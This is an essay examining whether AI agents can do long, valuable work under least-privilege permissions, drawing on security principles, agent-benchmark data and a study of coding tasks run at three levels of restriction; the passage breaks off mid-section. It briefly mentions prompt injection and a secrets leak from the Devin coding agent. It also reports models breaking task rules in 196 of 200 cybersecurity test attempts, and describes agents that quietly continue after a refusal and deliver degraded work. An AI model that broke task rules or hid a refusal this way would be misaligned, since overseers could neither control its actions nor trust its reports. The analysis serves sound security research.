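# Whether valuable long-running work by AI agents can be done with least-privilege access

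## The question, its terms and the two positions

Least privilege is a rule of computer security under which a program or a person holds only the access that the current job requires. For example, a clerk who prints invoices can open the invoice file and use the printer but cannot open the payroll. Engineers have applied the rule, unevenly, to operating systems, databases and company networks for about half a century. It is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools (a command line, a browser, a database client), reading the results and choosing its next step, so nobody writes out the steps beforehand. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement, in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model completes it by calling tools in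 a loop.

The question is whether agents can do long, economically valuable work under that rule. A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours or more, such as moving an application to a new database or closing a company's quarterly accounts. One position is that such work can be split into pieces that each need little access, so tight permissions hinder it little. The other is that agents need broad access because much of the valuable work is open-ended, and the worker discovers the relevant systems, files or tools only while doing it, so nobody can list them in advance.

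The answer affects how agents can be kept from doing damage. Where tight permissions are workable, a database rejects a forbidden deletion no matter what the model attempts. Elsewhere, safety depends more on the model's own behavior. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model "to never do X" gives only a statistical guarantee that varies with the inputs and context.

### Least privilege and allow-lists

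The least-privilege rule took shape on Multics, an early time-sharing system that let many people use one computer at once. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles from his Multics experience in a 1974 article, which he and Michael Schroeder expanded the next year into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege, or permission, is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, so reading the customer database and writing to it require separate privileges.

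Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact in unintended ways, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege. They compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule. In another of their examples, an airline reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline may withhold the list even from an honest reservation agent, so that a request from the police reaches the right level of management.

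An allow-list puts the rule into practice. It is a written list of permitted operations or destinations, with everything else denied. Saltzer and Schroeder called the underlying idea "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argued that mistakes in an allow-list are easier to notice than mistakes in a list of forbidden operations. If an allow-list omits something a worker needs, the system refuses the worker, who complains, and somebody corrects the list. Leaving a dangerous operation off a list of forbidden ones doesn't disrupt ordinary use, so the gap may stay open for years.

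This safety has a drawback for an agent on a long job, since each omission from the list interrupts its work. Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem. They wrote that the need to change access while programs are running "introduces much complexity into protection systems", and gave the example of an owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off may ruin the work. They also did not treat their principles as absolute. They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" and that a design that violates one deserves careful review. By that standard, giving an agent more access than it needs is a sign of possible trouble but doesn't prove that the design is bad.

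Agents add another layer of software, the harness, which gives the model tools, runs its commands and applies permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish the tools that a harness makes available from the uses that a user has authorised. An email tool may be able to write to anybody, even though the user meant the agent to write to one person. In their example, a mail service receives a credential that grants only a general permission to send mail. The service checks the credential correctly but still allows a message to the wrong recipient, because the credential omits the limit in the user's instruction.

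### What a job needs and what the agent holds

Some notation makes the disagreement easier to state. Let *N* be the needed set, the privileges that one successful way of doing the task uses. Let *G* be the granted set, the privileges that the agent holds while it works. They can differ in two directions:

- The shortfall, *N* − *G*, contains what the agent needs and does not have.
- The excess, *G* − *N*, contains what the agent has and does not need.

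The agent can finish by the chosen route only if the shortfall is empty (*N* ⊆ *G*). Under least privilege, the excess should also be empty, so that *G* = *N*. Zhou and Zhang write the condition for finishing as *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, where π is a plan and *A*(π) is the set of permissions it requires. Two plans for the same task may require different permissions, so *N* depends on how the task is done and may not be unique.

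Anyone who must write *G* without knowing *N* can add privileges to reduce the likely shortfall, but this increases the excess. The problem is usually worse for long tasks, because they have more items to miss and one missing item can stall a job. Suppose, for illustration, that the author of a list has a 98 per cent chance of thinking of each privilege a job will need, independently of the others. The list would then be complete about 82 per cent of the time for a job that needs ten privileges, and about 45 per cent of the time for a job that needs forty. Real privileges come in clusters (someone who remembers the test server will probably remember its logs), so the true decline is likely to be gentler.

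The number of excess permissions is also a poor measure of their danger. A hundred unneeded permissions to read public documentation are less dangerous than one to delete a database.

Take an invented case. A company's billing application no longer builds, which means that the automatic process that assembles it from source code ends in an error. An engineer asks an agent to fix it. The harness lets the agent read and edit the application's repository, the store that holds its source code, and run the tests:

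*G* = {read repository, edit repository, run tests}

For the first hour this is enough. The agent reads the error log, reproduces the failure, corrects two outdated function calls and runs the build again. Now a different error appears. The application depends on a package of currency-rounding code that another team maintains, and the build cannot find the version it wants. The package sits in a private registry, a server from which the company's programs download in-house code. To learn which version still works with the billing application, the agent has to list the available versions and download two or three. The request had been "fix the failing build", and the engineer who wrote it may never have heard of the rounding package. So:

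*N* = {read repository, edit repository, run tests, read the rounding package}

The shortfall has one member and the excess has none. Whoever controls access to the registry decides what happens next. The engineer might paste in her own registry credential, which takes ten seconds. This removes the shortfall, but the credential also lets the agent read every other package, publish new versions and delete old ones. If the agent publishes a broken version of a package by mistake, every application that uses that package breaks. She might instead issue a credential that can only read the rounding package, in which case *G* = *N* and the rule holds exactly. If she refuses to grant access, the agent either stops and reports what is missing, or writes its own rounding code, which may pass the tests and still be wrong by a cent on some invoices.

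### Broad access and unforeseen access

Access is broad when it reaches many resources or powerful operations, and unforeseen when nobody listed it before the work began. These properties are easy to confuse, but access can have one without the other. In the registry case, the agent needed access that was unforeseen but narrow and read-only. A nightly backup program has broad access that is foreseen, since whoever installs it knows it will read every file on the disk.

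Unforeseen needs justify giving an agent access to everything only if they are so many or so wide that together they amount to broad access, or if granting each one as it comes up takes too much time or effort. Neither seems true of the registry, where access took one request and perhaps a few minutes' wait. Both might be true when a live system is failing and the cause could lie anywhere in it, which is why live debugging is the standard counterexample to least privilege for agents.

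Read and write access also need to be considered separately. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, contrast "low-risk reads" with "high-consequence writes", though they treat both as matters for authorisation. The contrast suggests a compromise in which an agent has broad read access and narrow write access. This has some appeal because discovery is mostly reading. The agent in the example had to read the registry to learn what the build needed, but had no reason to change it.

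Reading can also cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder list the unauthorised release of information alongside unauthorised modification and the denial of use to others. An agent that can read customer records and send messages can leak those records. Reading also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which it wrongly treats text in a document, page or tool result as an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues studied 11 real attacks on agentic systems and found that several violated least privilege, including one that leaked secrets from the coding agent Devin.

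Even the distinction between a read and a change can be unclear. Downloading a package only reads from the registry, but some package managers run a script from the package when they install it, so the agent's machine executes code that somebody else wrote. A read-only permission protects the registry but not the agent's machine.

### The case for restriction

The claim that agents can do long, valuable work under least privilege rests on four conditions:

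1. People or software can divide the work into parts.
2. Each part needs only narrow access.
3. Somebody can foresee that access.
4. The restriction costs less than it is worth.

If all four hold for a job, a company can give each part a small granted set, expect few shortfalls, and benefit overall. Different writers have defended different pieces of this argument, and none of them should be held responsible for all of it.

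*Division.* The most general defence of dividing work among AI systems comes from K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues against picturing advanced AI as a single mind-like agent. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", general capability comes from many systems that each perform tasks, some of which can develop new services. Agents are one class of product among others. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "agents are not central, they are products". He holds that broad capabilities "are best built by composing well-focused competencies", and that the structure of real-world tasks favours breaking them down finely.

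For the failing build, that might mean one agent that diagnoses the fault, another that fetches packages and a third that edits code. Dividing the job helps limit permissions only if the agents have separate access. Ten sub-agents (agents that receive part of a task from another agent) that share one credential leave *G* as wide as it was. Timing is also a problem, because only the diagnosis showed that an agent was needed to fetch packages. If somebody had divided the job at nine in the morning, they might not have included that agent.

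*Narrow access.* Drexler also argues that people can describe and limit the objectives of a bounded task, and that restricting resources and information at a system's boundaries constrains what it can do. He adds that a system can be tightly focused on a task without tight limits on its knowledge of the world. Similarly, a model trained on much of the internet can be given permission to open only three files.

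Drexler is writing about the architecture of very capable AI, though, so applying his argument to file permissions and registry credentials is an analogy. The analogy is fair for translating a contract, a bounded task with bounded materials. It is weaker for a request such as "find out why revenue fell in March", which has a clear objective but might require looking at any record the company keeps. Drexler also says that the services model mitigates the control problems of general agents but does not solve them, and that the conditions for keeping agent-like behaviour from emerging among services need further study.

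With conventional software, the developer foresees what access the program will need. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app. The developer builds it for a fixed set of purposes and selects its permissions from a menu, and anyone with the code can analyse whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code, so somebody has to predict the privileges it needs from its task. Sometimes this is easy. For the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab hosts source code and discussions of faults in it), Christodorescu and colleagues derive a three-line policy that lets the agent visit that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

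How much foresight the argument requires is open to dispute. On a strict reading, somebody must list all the access before the job starts, and the registry case fails. On a looser reading, somebody only has to be able to recognise and approve each privilege before the step that uses it. Zhou and Zhang recommend something close to this. The user first authorises limited exploration, the agent uses what it learns to look for an adequate plan within the existing grant, and any expansion goes back to the user as a separate request. They observe that choosing a plan may take less access than carrying it out. The registry case easily passes on the looser reading, but the condition about overhead then becomes harder to meet, because requests take time and somebody has to answer them.

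Suppose a finished job is worth *v*, restricting the agent's access lowers the chance of finishing by *q*, and setting up permissions and waiting for approvals costs *c*. The restriction is worth having if the expected damage it prevents, *d*, is greater than *qv* + *c*. For example, with invented numbers, if the job is worth $1,000, the restriction lowers the chance of success by five percentage points and the staff time costs $20, the restriction has to prevent more than $70 of expected damage. An unrestricted agent with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss carries $100 of expected damage, so the restriction is worth having, but at one in 20,000 the expected damage is $50 and it isn't. Hardly anyone who deploys a new agent has enough experience to tell which of those probabilities is right, which may partly explain why sensible people disagree about how much restriction to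 accept.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to defending the condition about cost. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they look for controls between leaving safety decisions to the model and having a human approve every action. They expect approval of every action to fail in most settings because it removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the human starts approving actions without checking them or the product loses to a less safe one. Their better options include least privilege, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, and designs that make state-changing actions reversible. Their objection does not seem to apply to permissions granted in advance, since these work without a person at each step.

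They write that designers can build protections of this kind for AI systems "in consequential settings". This is a much weaker claim than saying that an agent can do a week of open-ended work with a narrow set of permissions. They also note that anyone who has tried to outsource software development knows that specifying what one wants is a surprisingly large part of the effort. Writing a tight permission list also requires this kind of specification, so it may take considerable effort too.

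### The case that the work needs freer agents

The opposing case has a part about the nature of the work and a part about competition.

Three recent security papers support the claim about the work. Zhou and Zhang write that an agent's plan is "often incomplete" when the user delegates authority to it. The code of a conventional distributed system fixes which component calls which, but an agent may discover a resource or switch to another tool only after it has examined intermediate results. Surapani and colleagues similarly distinguish earlier software agents, which chose from predefined sets of actions, from language-model agents, which revise their actions over long horizons. The number of tools is also growing. An empirical study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol,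 a standard for connecting models to tools. Few of those tools will matter to any given company, but it is hard to list in advance the tools that an agent will select at run time.

Christodorescu and colleagues add an example of why discovery can be worth its drawbacks. A user asks an agent to summarise issue 745. The agent reads the page, sees that the issue depends on another one, and decides to summarise both so that the answer is complete. They regard this ability to refine an underspecified instruction as highly desirable, because the user doesn't have to specify everything in the first prompt. An attacker can exploit the same ability by planting an instruction. They distinguish the good case from the bad by the source of the text that prompted the change and by how far it changed the task.

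The example also weakens the 1975 argument for allow-lists, in which Saltzer and Schroeder counted on wrongful refusals being noticed quickly. A policy derived from the literal request would block the linked issue, but the agent might not stop and complain, as a clerk who was refused access would. It might summarize issue 745 alone. The summary would be fluent but much less useful, and the user would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. When an agent carries on after a refusal, the effect can show up as lower-quality work, which is much harder to trace back to a permission.

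None of the three papers concludes that agents should hold broad access. Zhou and Zhang propose staged authorisation. Surapani and colleagues want a decision on each action instead of "broad, up-front trust". Christodorescu and colleagues call for research on how to predict policies from tasks and revise those policies safely as tasks change. Together, the papers make a strong case against the strict reading of foresight, but not against the looser one.

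The part about competition draws most on Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues against a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to answering questions while humans carry out every action. He expects such systems, which he calls tool AIs, to lose to agents because agents act without waiting for a person. He also argues that agents learn and reason better because they can choose what to look at next, how long to compute and which data to gather.

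He illustrates the waiting with Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up one part of a process according to the share of time the other parts take. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. Similarly, an agent that spends half a job waiting for approvals can at best halve the total time by working faster. Permissions set before the job starts add no such wait, so this objection applies to access that people approve piece by piece.

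Gwern was arguing against an AI that takes no actions at all. An agent with narrow permissions still acts, chooses and explores within its limits, so much of his argument does not apply to it. His point about the value of choosing where to look applies best. One of his examples is clinical-style trials that examine their data as they go, which can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need. An agent benefits similarly when it can decide for itself to check the registry or the linked issue. This supports giving agents broad read access, but is a much weaker argument for letting them change things freely.

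Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool can, and sometimes more. Applied to permissions, the argument would be that an agent with a larger *G* can do everything it could do with a smaller one. This is correct about capability, but it leaves out the damage that the extra permissions make possible. Gwern adds the proviso that the agent can learn to stop acting where action does not help. The corresponding proviso here is that the agent can be relied on not to use its extra permissions, but least privilege was supposed to make such good conduct less important.

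Critics of Drexler's model have made a related point. The forum reply *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that agents have a practical advantage because they can get things done without a person at each step and break a problem into subproblems by themselves. This second ability counts against the condition about division. If the agent divides the task while it works, nobody has a list of the parts at the start, however neatly they are separated. The reply also quotes Drexler's disclaimer that his intention "is not to disregard agent-focused concerns", so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

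The writers disagree about whether competition punishes restraint, which is an empirical question. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there". Drexler sees little competitive incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, and expects that asking humans for advice will often be economical. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and they point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as conservative in deployment, leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was set to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped to cause these outcomes. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of companies in an industry where a regulator can take a car off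 the road. An agent that repairs software builds needs no licence, and a company that gives it too much access may not discover the mistake for a long time.

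## Paid tasks supplied with all their files, and how far they represent paid work

Restricting an agent's access should hinder its work least when a job arrives with everything the worker needs. Somebody has already decided which files matter, so the permission list can name them. Two collections of test tasks come close to this. OpenAI built GDPval from the work of professionals in ordinary occupations. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built the Remote Labor Index from the work of freelancers. Both use the kinds of work people are paid to do, and much of it takes a long time.

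### Two collections of packaged work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. Its tasks come from people with at least four years' experience in those occupations (the average was 14), including a nurse, an industrial engineer and a commercial property broker. Each expert wrote a request based on real work and supplied a finished product. About two thirds of the tasks need reference files, such as spreadsheets, design drawings or recordings. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published scores come from a public subset of 220.

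Other experts in the same occupation grade the work. They see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, which they rank. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a model, partly because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished work instead. They paid 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, an average of $41 for each sample of a past project. They collected 550 projects this way, added a few from other sources, and kept 240 after filtering. Each project has a written brief, a folder of input files and the product a professional made from them. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, games and data analysis. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as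 at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides.

| | GDPval, public subset | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 | 240 |
| Professional's time, mean | 9.5 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Professional's time, median | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Price, mean | $398 | $633 |
| Price, median | $175 | $200 |
| Basis of the price | Hours multiplied by the occupation's median wage | What the freelancer earned, or a fair price by the freelancer's estimate |

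(Patwardhan and colleagues also give an average of about seven hours elsewhere in their paper.) The longest freelance project took 450 hours.

A long task can need little access. One freelance brief asks for a sixty-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only input file is a recording of the voiceover. The animator has to draw, time and revise every scene, but needs nothing else from the client's computers.

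### Scores, and what they measure

In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. That figure is now a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced the model several times. Also in October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of projects to the required standard.

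The freelance score has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5 (about 38 of the 240 projects), 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent in July. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page also has 15.8 per cent, but it lists no model newer than Fable 5, so the current best agents may do better.

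These scores mostly reflect skill. Both tests supply the inputs, yet in the same month the best results were 47.6 and 2.5 per cent. The tests are graded differently, and the freelance projects involve far more design, video and sound. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators gave in roughly 400 evaluations. Poor quality affected 46 per cent of the products, missing or incomplete parts affected 36 per cent, and smaller shares had corrupted files or inconsistencies. They do not list missing permissions as a category.

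Neither team isolated the effect of access, so we cannot tell from the scores how much restricting it would reduce performance. In one experiment Patwardhan and colleagues let GPT-5 fetch data from the web, but they also had it make four attempts and kept the best. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent of projects with a command line and 0.8 per cent with control of a graphical desktop, but the two set-ups used different harnesses. The agents also had more than the supplied files. OpenAI's models could search the web, and the Center for AI Safety now gives each agent a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours and, where a task needs it, a powerful graphics processor. Mazeika and colleagues wrote a list of forbidden web domains to stop agents from finding finished versions of some projects online. Unlike an allow-list, it has the weakness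 that Saltzer and Schroeder described, because a missing domain may go unnoticed.

The human work is better evidence that restricted access can be enough. A professional completed every project, and reviewers checked that the brief and files were sufficient, so these jobs can be done with only narrow access to the client's material. An agent that fails at them lacks ability, and more permissions on the client's systems would probably not help it.

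### The access that one job needs

In one published brief from the Remote Labor Index, a client asks for an interactive dashboard about the World Happiness Report, which compares countries by a happiness score. The dashboard must have a world map shaded by score and a second chart that responds when the reader selects a country. The finished product is a self-contained folder of web files. The only input is a spreadsheet, which must be the sole source for the scores.

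An agent could do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach. It would need roughly this access:

| Access | Purpose | Does the brief mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the brief and the spreadsheet | Obtain the requirements and the scores | Yes |
| Write to one output folder | Deliver the web files | Yes |
| Run code and open a browser in the sandbox | Build and test the dashboard | No, but the job implies it |
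| Read a charting library | Draw the charts | Yes, as "any required libraries" |
| Read a file of country outlines | Draw the map | No |

Even here, listing what the agent needs takes a little thought. The client supplied only the scores, but the map also needs the countries' outlines. Whoever sets up the sandbox can install a charting library that includes them, or let the agent download the library and outlines from one approved server. Anyone who has made such a map would probably foresee this need within a minute.

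No item on the list lets the agent change anything outside its own folder. If it deleted every file it could reach, the client would lose only a copy of a spreadsheet and an unfinished dashboard. The desktop that the Center for AI Safety provides includes many programs this job doesn't need, such as ones for music editing and 3D modelling, but they hardly matter because they aren't connected to anything the client values. Broad web access would matter more if the spreadsheet held salaries, because even a request to fetch a page can carry data out in the web address. Limiting downloads to one server removes most of that risk with little downside.

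The dashboard therefore meets all four conditions for restriction. The client has already separated it from the rest of the organisation's work, so it doesn't need dividing.

Now imagine the same job inside a statistics office. A manager asks for "a dashboard of the latest happiness figures" and attaches nothing. The worker has to find the current spreadsheet among several old ones, ask a colleague about a country with a missing score, and publish the result on the office's website. In the notation used earlier, the needed set becomes

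*N* = *N*(find) ∪ *N*(make) ∪ *N*(publish)

where ∪ means that the sets are combined. The benchmark contains only *N*(make). Finding the data could require read access to a shared drive, and publishing requires write access to a live website. Those two parts may take a small share of the hours, but they account for most of the risk.

### What packaging removes

GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives the full context in the prompt, while real workers often have to find out what the task is. Mazeika and colleagues excluded open-ended contractor roles, teamwork, contact with clients, and work on clients' live services, such as testing a website. When cleaning the remaining projects, they required each brief and its files to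 be sufficient without outside information.

The gap is clearest for work on computer systems. Upwork's IT and Networking group includes database administration, network administration and DevOps (deploying and running software). Mazeika and colleagues did not exclude this group by name, but none of the categories they list for the finished set belongs to it. A client who wants a 3D model of a ring can email a photograph of it to a stranger, but it is much harder to supply a malfunctioning network as a set of files.

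Supplying the files with each task also means that nobody has to predict which files the work will need. The freelancers assembled the input files after finishing their projects, and the researchers went back to them for clarifications and missing materials. GDPval's reviewers likewise checked that another member of the occupation could complete each task with the context provided, and the experts revised tasks that fell short. These are sensible ways to build a fair test, but they mean that each package is based on what the job turned out to need. A company that sets permissions before the work starts doesn't yet know this.

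We can't use the sample to estimate how much paid work has a complete list of inputs at the start, because the researchers selected tasks for having one. Nearly every task in the sample would have a complete list whether the share in the wider economy were 10 per cent or 90. The proportion of projects the researchers kept doesn't help either, because they also dropped projects for reasons such as file formats and privacy.

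Tasks packaged with their files can still represent real work. GDPval's experts rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represent the occupation, and graders considered 89 per cent of them specified about as well as real assignments. Many professionals receive requests with files attached. In a company, though, somebody with wider access usually chose those files, and that person's work is part of the effort needed to produce the result.

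Some of the excluded work would suit tight permissions well. Testing a client's website, for example, may require only its address and a test account. Researchers avoid live services because they want every agent to face the same task and don't want to break anything, so the exclusions aren't evidence that the work needs broad access.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and a third called APEX-Agents for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect progress on the tests to accompany real usefulness. But they do not think high scores would imply that AI can automate digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. That seems right, and it limits what the tests can show about permissions too. They are evidence that narrow access is enough for the parts of a job that can be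 supplied with all their files, but they provide little evidence about the rest.

### Work in which the agent must find things out

Tasks supplied with all their files lack what *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls work openness. The paper defines a job's "task world" as the objects, interfaces, rules and people relevant to it, and work openness as the extent to which the agent must discover that world while it works, instead of receiving it with the request. In the paper's example, one agent edits a repository whose relevant files the request names, and another must first locate those files. Openness also covers permissions, since an agent may have to find out which actions it is authorised to take.

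Openness is separate from persistence, which concerns when the agent's responsibility ends. Some work ends on delivery, while other work stays open until somebody approves it or for as long as later events may require changes. By these definitions, the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are close to fully closed, and they end on delivery. Neither openness nor persistence depends on how long a task takes. A freelancer can spend a hundred hours on a supplied floor plan, while an agent that checks a service for ten minutes each week may have to trace a new fault through parts of the system that nobody mentioned.

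Xu and colleagues also describe a job much like the dashboard one. An agent must keep a business report up to date until somebody approves it. During the review, new figures arrive in a workbook that supplies data to the one the report uses. The request names neither this workbook nor the person responsible for its data. The agent has to find both and confirm that it is allowed to read the workbook before it can correct the report.

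This is a failure of foresight, and a list of permissions written at the start would have stopped the job. But the missing permission, to read one more workbook, is tiny, as it was with the rounding package in the failing build.

Their banking example is harder. A customer asks an agent to unlock a card. The agent looks up the bank's policy and the card's status, and learns that a security hold forbids unlocking, so it must offer to refer the customer to the security team instead. The agent therefore discovers only halfway through the task whether it may unlock the card. A permission fixed in advance would either let it unlock this card or stop it from unlocking cards that have no hold. The bank's own software could check for a hold before any card is unlocked, which would enforce the rule without anyone having to predict the result. That works when someone has written the policy precisely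 enough for software to apply it.

Having to work out what to look for and how to proceed also makes a task harder, for reasons unrelated to permission. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data within the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the context, although it still had the same files. So if an agent fails at an open-ended job under tight permissions, the permissions may not be the cause. A fair test would have to give the same agent the same job with broader access.

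A newer test, GDPx, includes the search for files that GDPval leaves out. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers semiconductors and AI, announced it on 2 November 2026 as a replacement for GDPval. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish press report, agents doing the finance tasks must find what they need among thousands of files. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest overall score, 12 per cent, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. These figures shouldn't be compared with GDPval's 47.6 per cent, because the tasks and grading differ and safety filters lowered some of the scores. The finance result suggests that access to a large store of files is far from enough to make an agent useful.

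Suppose a finance task of this kind turns out to need five files out of 5,000. Nobody can name the five beforehand, so the owner can't grant access file by file in advance. The owner can grant access to the whole archive, but then the agent can read 4,995 files it doesn't need. Whether this counts as least privilege depends on how finely one divides the resources. The extra access is nearly harmless if the archive holds public company filings. If it holds client accounts, the owner may want a search service that returns only relevant documents, and must then rely on that service to find the right ones.

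Telling the agent which files to avoid is a weak alternative to restricting its access, because the model may not obey. Tamindir also reports that models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 attempts at cybersecurity tasks in GDPx's alignment tests. Those tests may have been designed to tempt models to break rules, so the rate in office work could be much lower.

### Agents already in use

Evidence from companies that use agents is much closer to real conditions than a benchmark that supplies every file a task needs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 30- to 90-minute interviews with teams about their agents' architecture, operating constraints and value. The interviews are confidential and the paper reports them only in aggregate, so readers cannot match an agent's restrictions to the value of its work.

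Usage data cover more agents in less detail. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which Surapani and colleagues cite, studies about 177,000 public tools for the Model Context Protocol. It sorts the tools by the kind of work they serve, how general they are and how directly they affect the world, with a separate class for tools that take actions. It estimates use from monthly downloads, which do not show what an agent was allowed to do with a tool. Public repositories are also unlikely to contain a connector that a company wrote for its own payroll system.

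If a better survey found that 95 per cent of deployed agents worked under tight permissions, that could mean tight permissions are enough for nearly all valuable work. It could also mean companies give agents only the jobs that suit tight permissions and leave the rest to people. The survey couldn't distinguish these explanations, because data about agents leaves out the jobs that companies never gave them. Researchers would have to ask companies which jobs they had considered giving to agents and rejected, and why.

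The number of steps an agent takes before a person intervenes is just as hard to interpret. A low number could mean that restricted access held the agent back because it lacked a permission. But the number could also be low for reasons other than restricted access, because the job was short, the model often makes mistakes, or the company requires a signature before payments.

Likewise, if most companies gave their agents broad access, this would not show that the work needed it. Broad access may just be the easiest to set up, as in the registry case.

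### Counting jobs and counting value

Even a perfect survey of jobs would leave open how much each one should count. Let *v*ᵢ be the value of job *i*, and let *f*ᵢ be 1 if an agent can do it under a narrow list of permissions and 0 if not. The share of *n* jobs that can be done this way is Σ*f*ᵢ / *n*, but their share of the total value is Σ*v*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ*v*ᵢ, and the two can differ widely. Suppose 90 of 100 jobs are worth $200 each and can be done this way, while the other 10 are worth $5,000 each and can't. Then the agent can do 90 per cent of the jobs, but they hold only about 26 per cent of the value.

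The Remote Labor Index tests agents' skill rather than their permissions, but it shows how weighting projects by value can change a result. In the 2025 results, Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2 per cent of the value. For all six agents in the main comparison, the share of value was less than half the share of projects. These comparisons rest on few successful projects, only about six for Manus. The pattern may also have changed, because long projects tend to be the expensive ones and the Center for AI Safety finds that newer models' success rate does not fall as projects take people longer.

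Nobody has published a comparable calculation for access. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Weighting projects by budget is better than counting them equally, but budgets don't show which of the client's systems the worker had to reach. An expensive project, such as a long animation made from one sound file, may require no access to those systems.

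Price is also an imperfect measure of value. GDPval multiplies hours by a median wage, which measures the cost of the labour rather than the value of the result. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their cost analysis also leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. If an engineer earning $75 an hour restored a failed payment system in twenty minutes, GDPval's formula would value the repair at $25, even if the company had been losing $10,000 a minute. Such urgent repairs may be a small part of all paid hours, but they are also the jobs for which it is hardest to predict what access the engineer will need.

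## Coding tasks run under three levels of security restriction

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, isolated the effect of permissions by giving the same agents the same tasks with different levels of access. They used the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an agent carries out by typing commands on a Linux computer. The tasks include compiling old software, training small models, recovering lost code and setting up web servers. The team's test software, Boundary-Bench, runs each task under three levels of restriction.

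The team tested 12 models, each in one harness. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four others in Terminus-2. Each model attempted every task three times at each level, for a total of 9,612 attempts. Each task's automatic check determined whether an attempt passed.

### How the operating system enforces the limits

At the open level, the agent runs as root, the Linux administrator account, and can change any file and reach any website. The non-root level gives it an ordinary user account. The strict level adds tighter limits on system privileges and restricts file writes and network access. Davidovich and colleagues based the strict level on security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but don't claim that it complies with them.

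The operating system enforces each limit:

- *System privileges.* The agent's account has no right to borrow root's powers, and the root password is locked. At the strict level, the kernel (the core of the operating system) also stops any program the agent starts from gaining extra rights. Attempts to mount a disk or change the firewall fail with an error.
- *File writes.* The strict level makes the system directories read-only. The agent can still write to its working folder, temporary storage and its harness's own folders.
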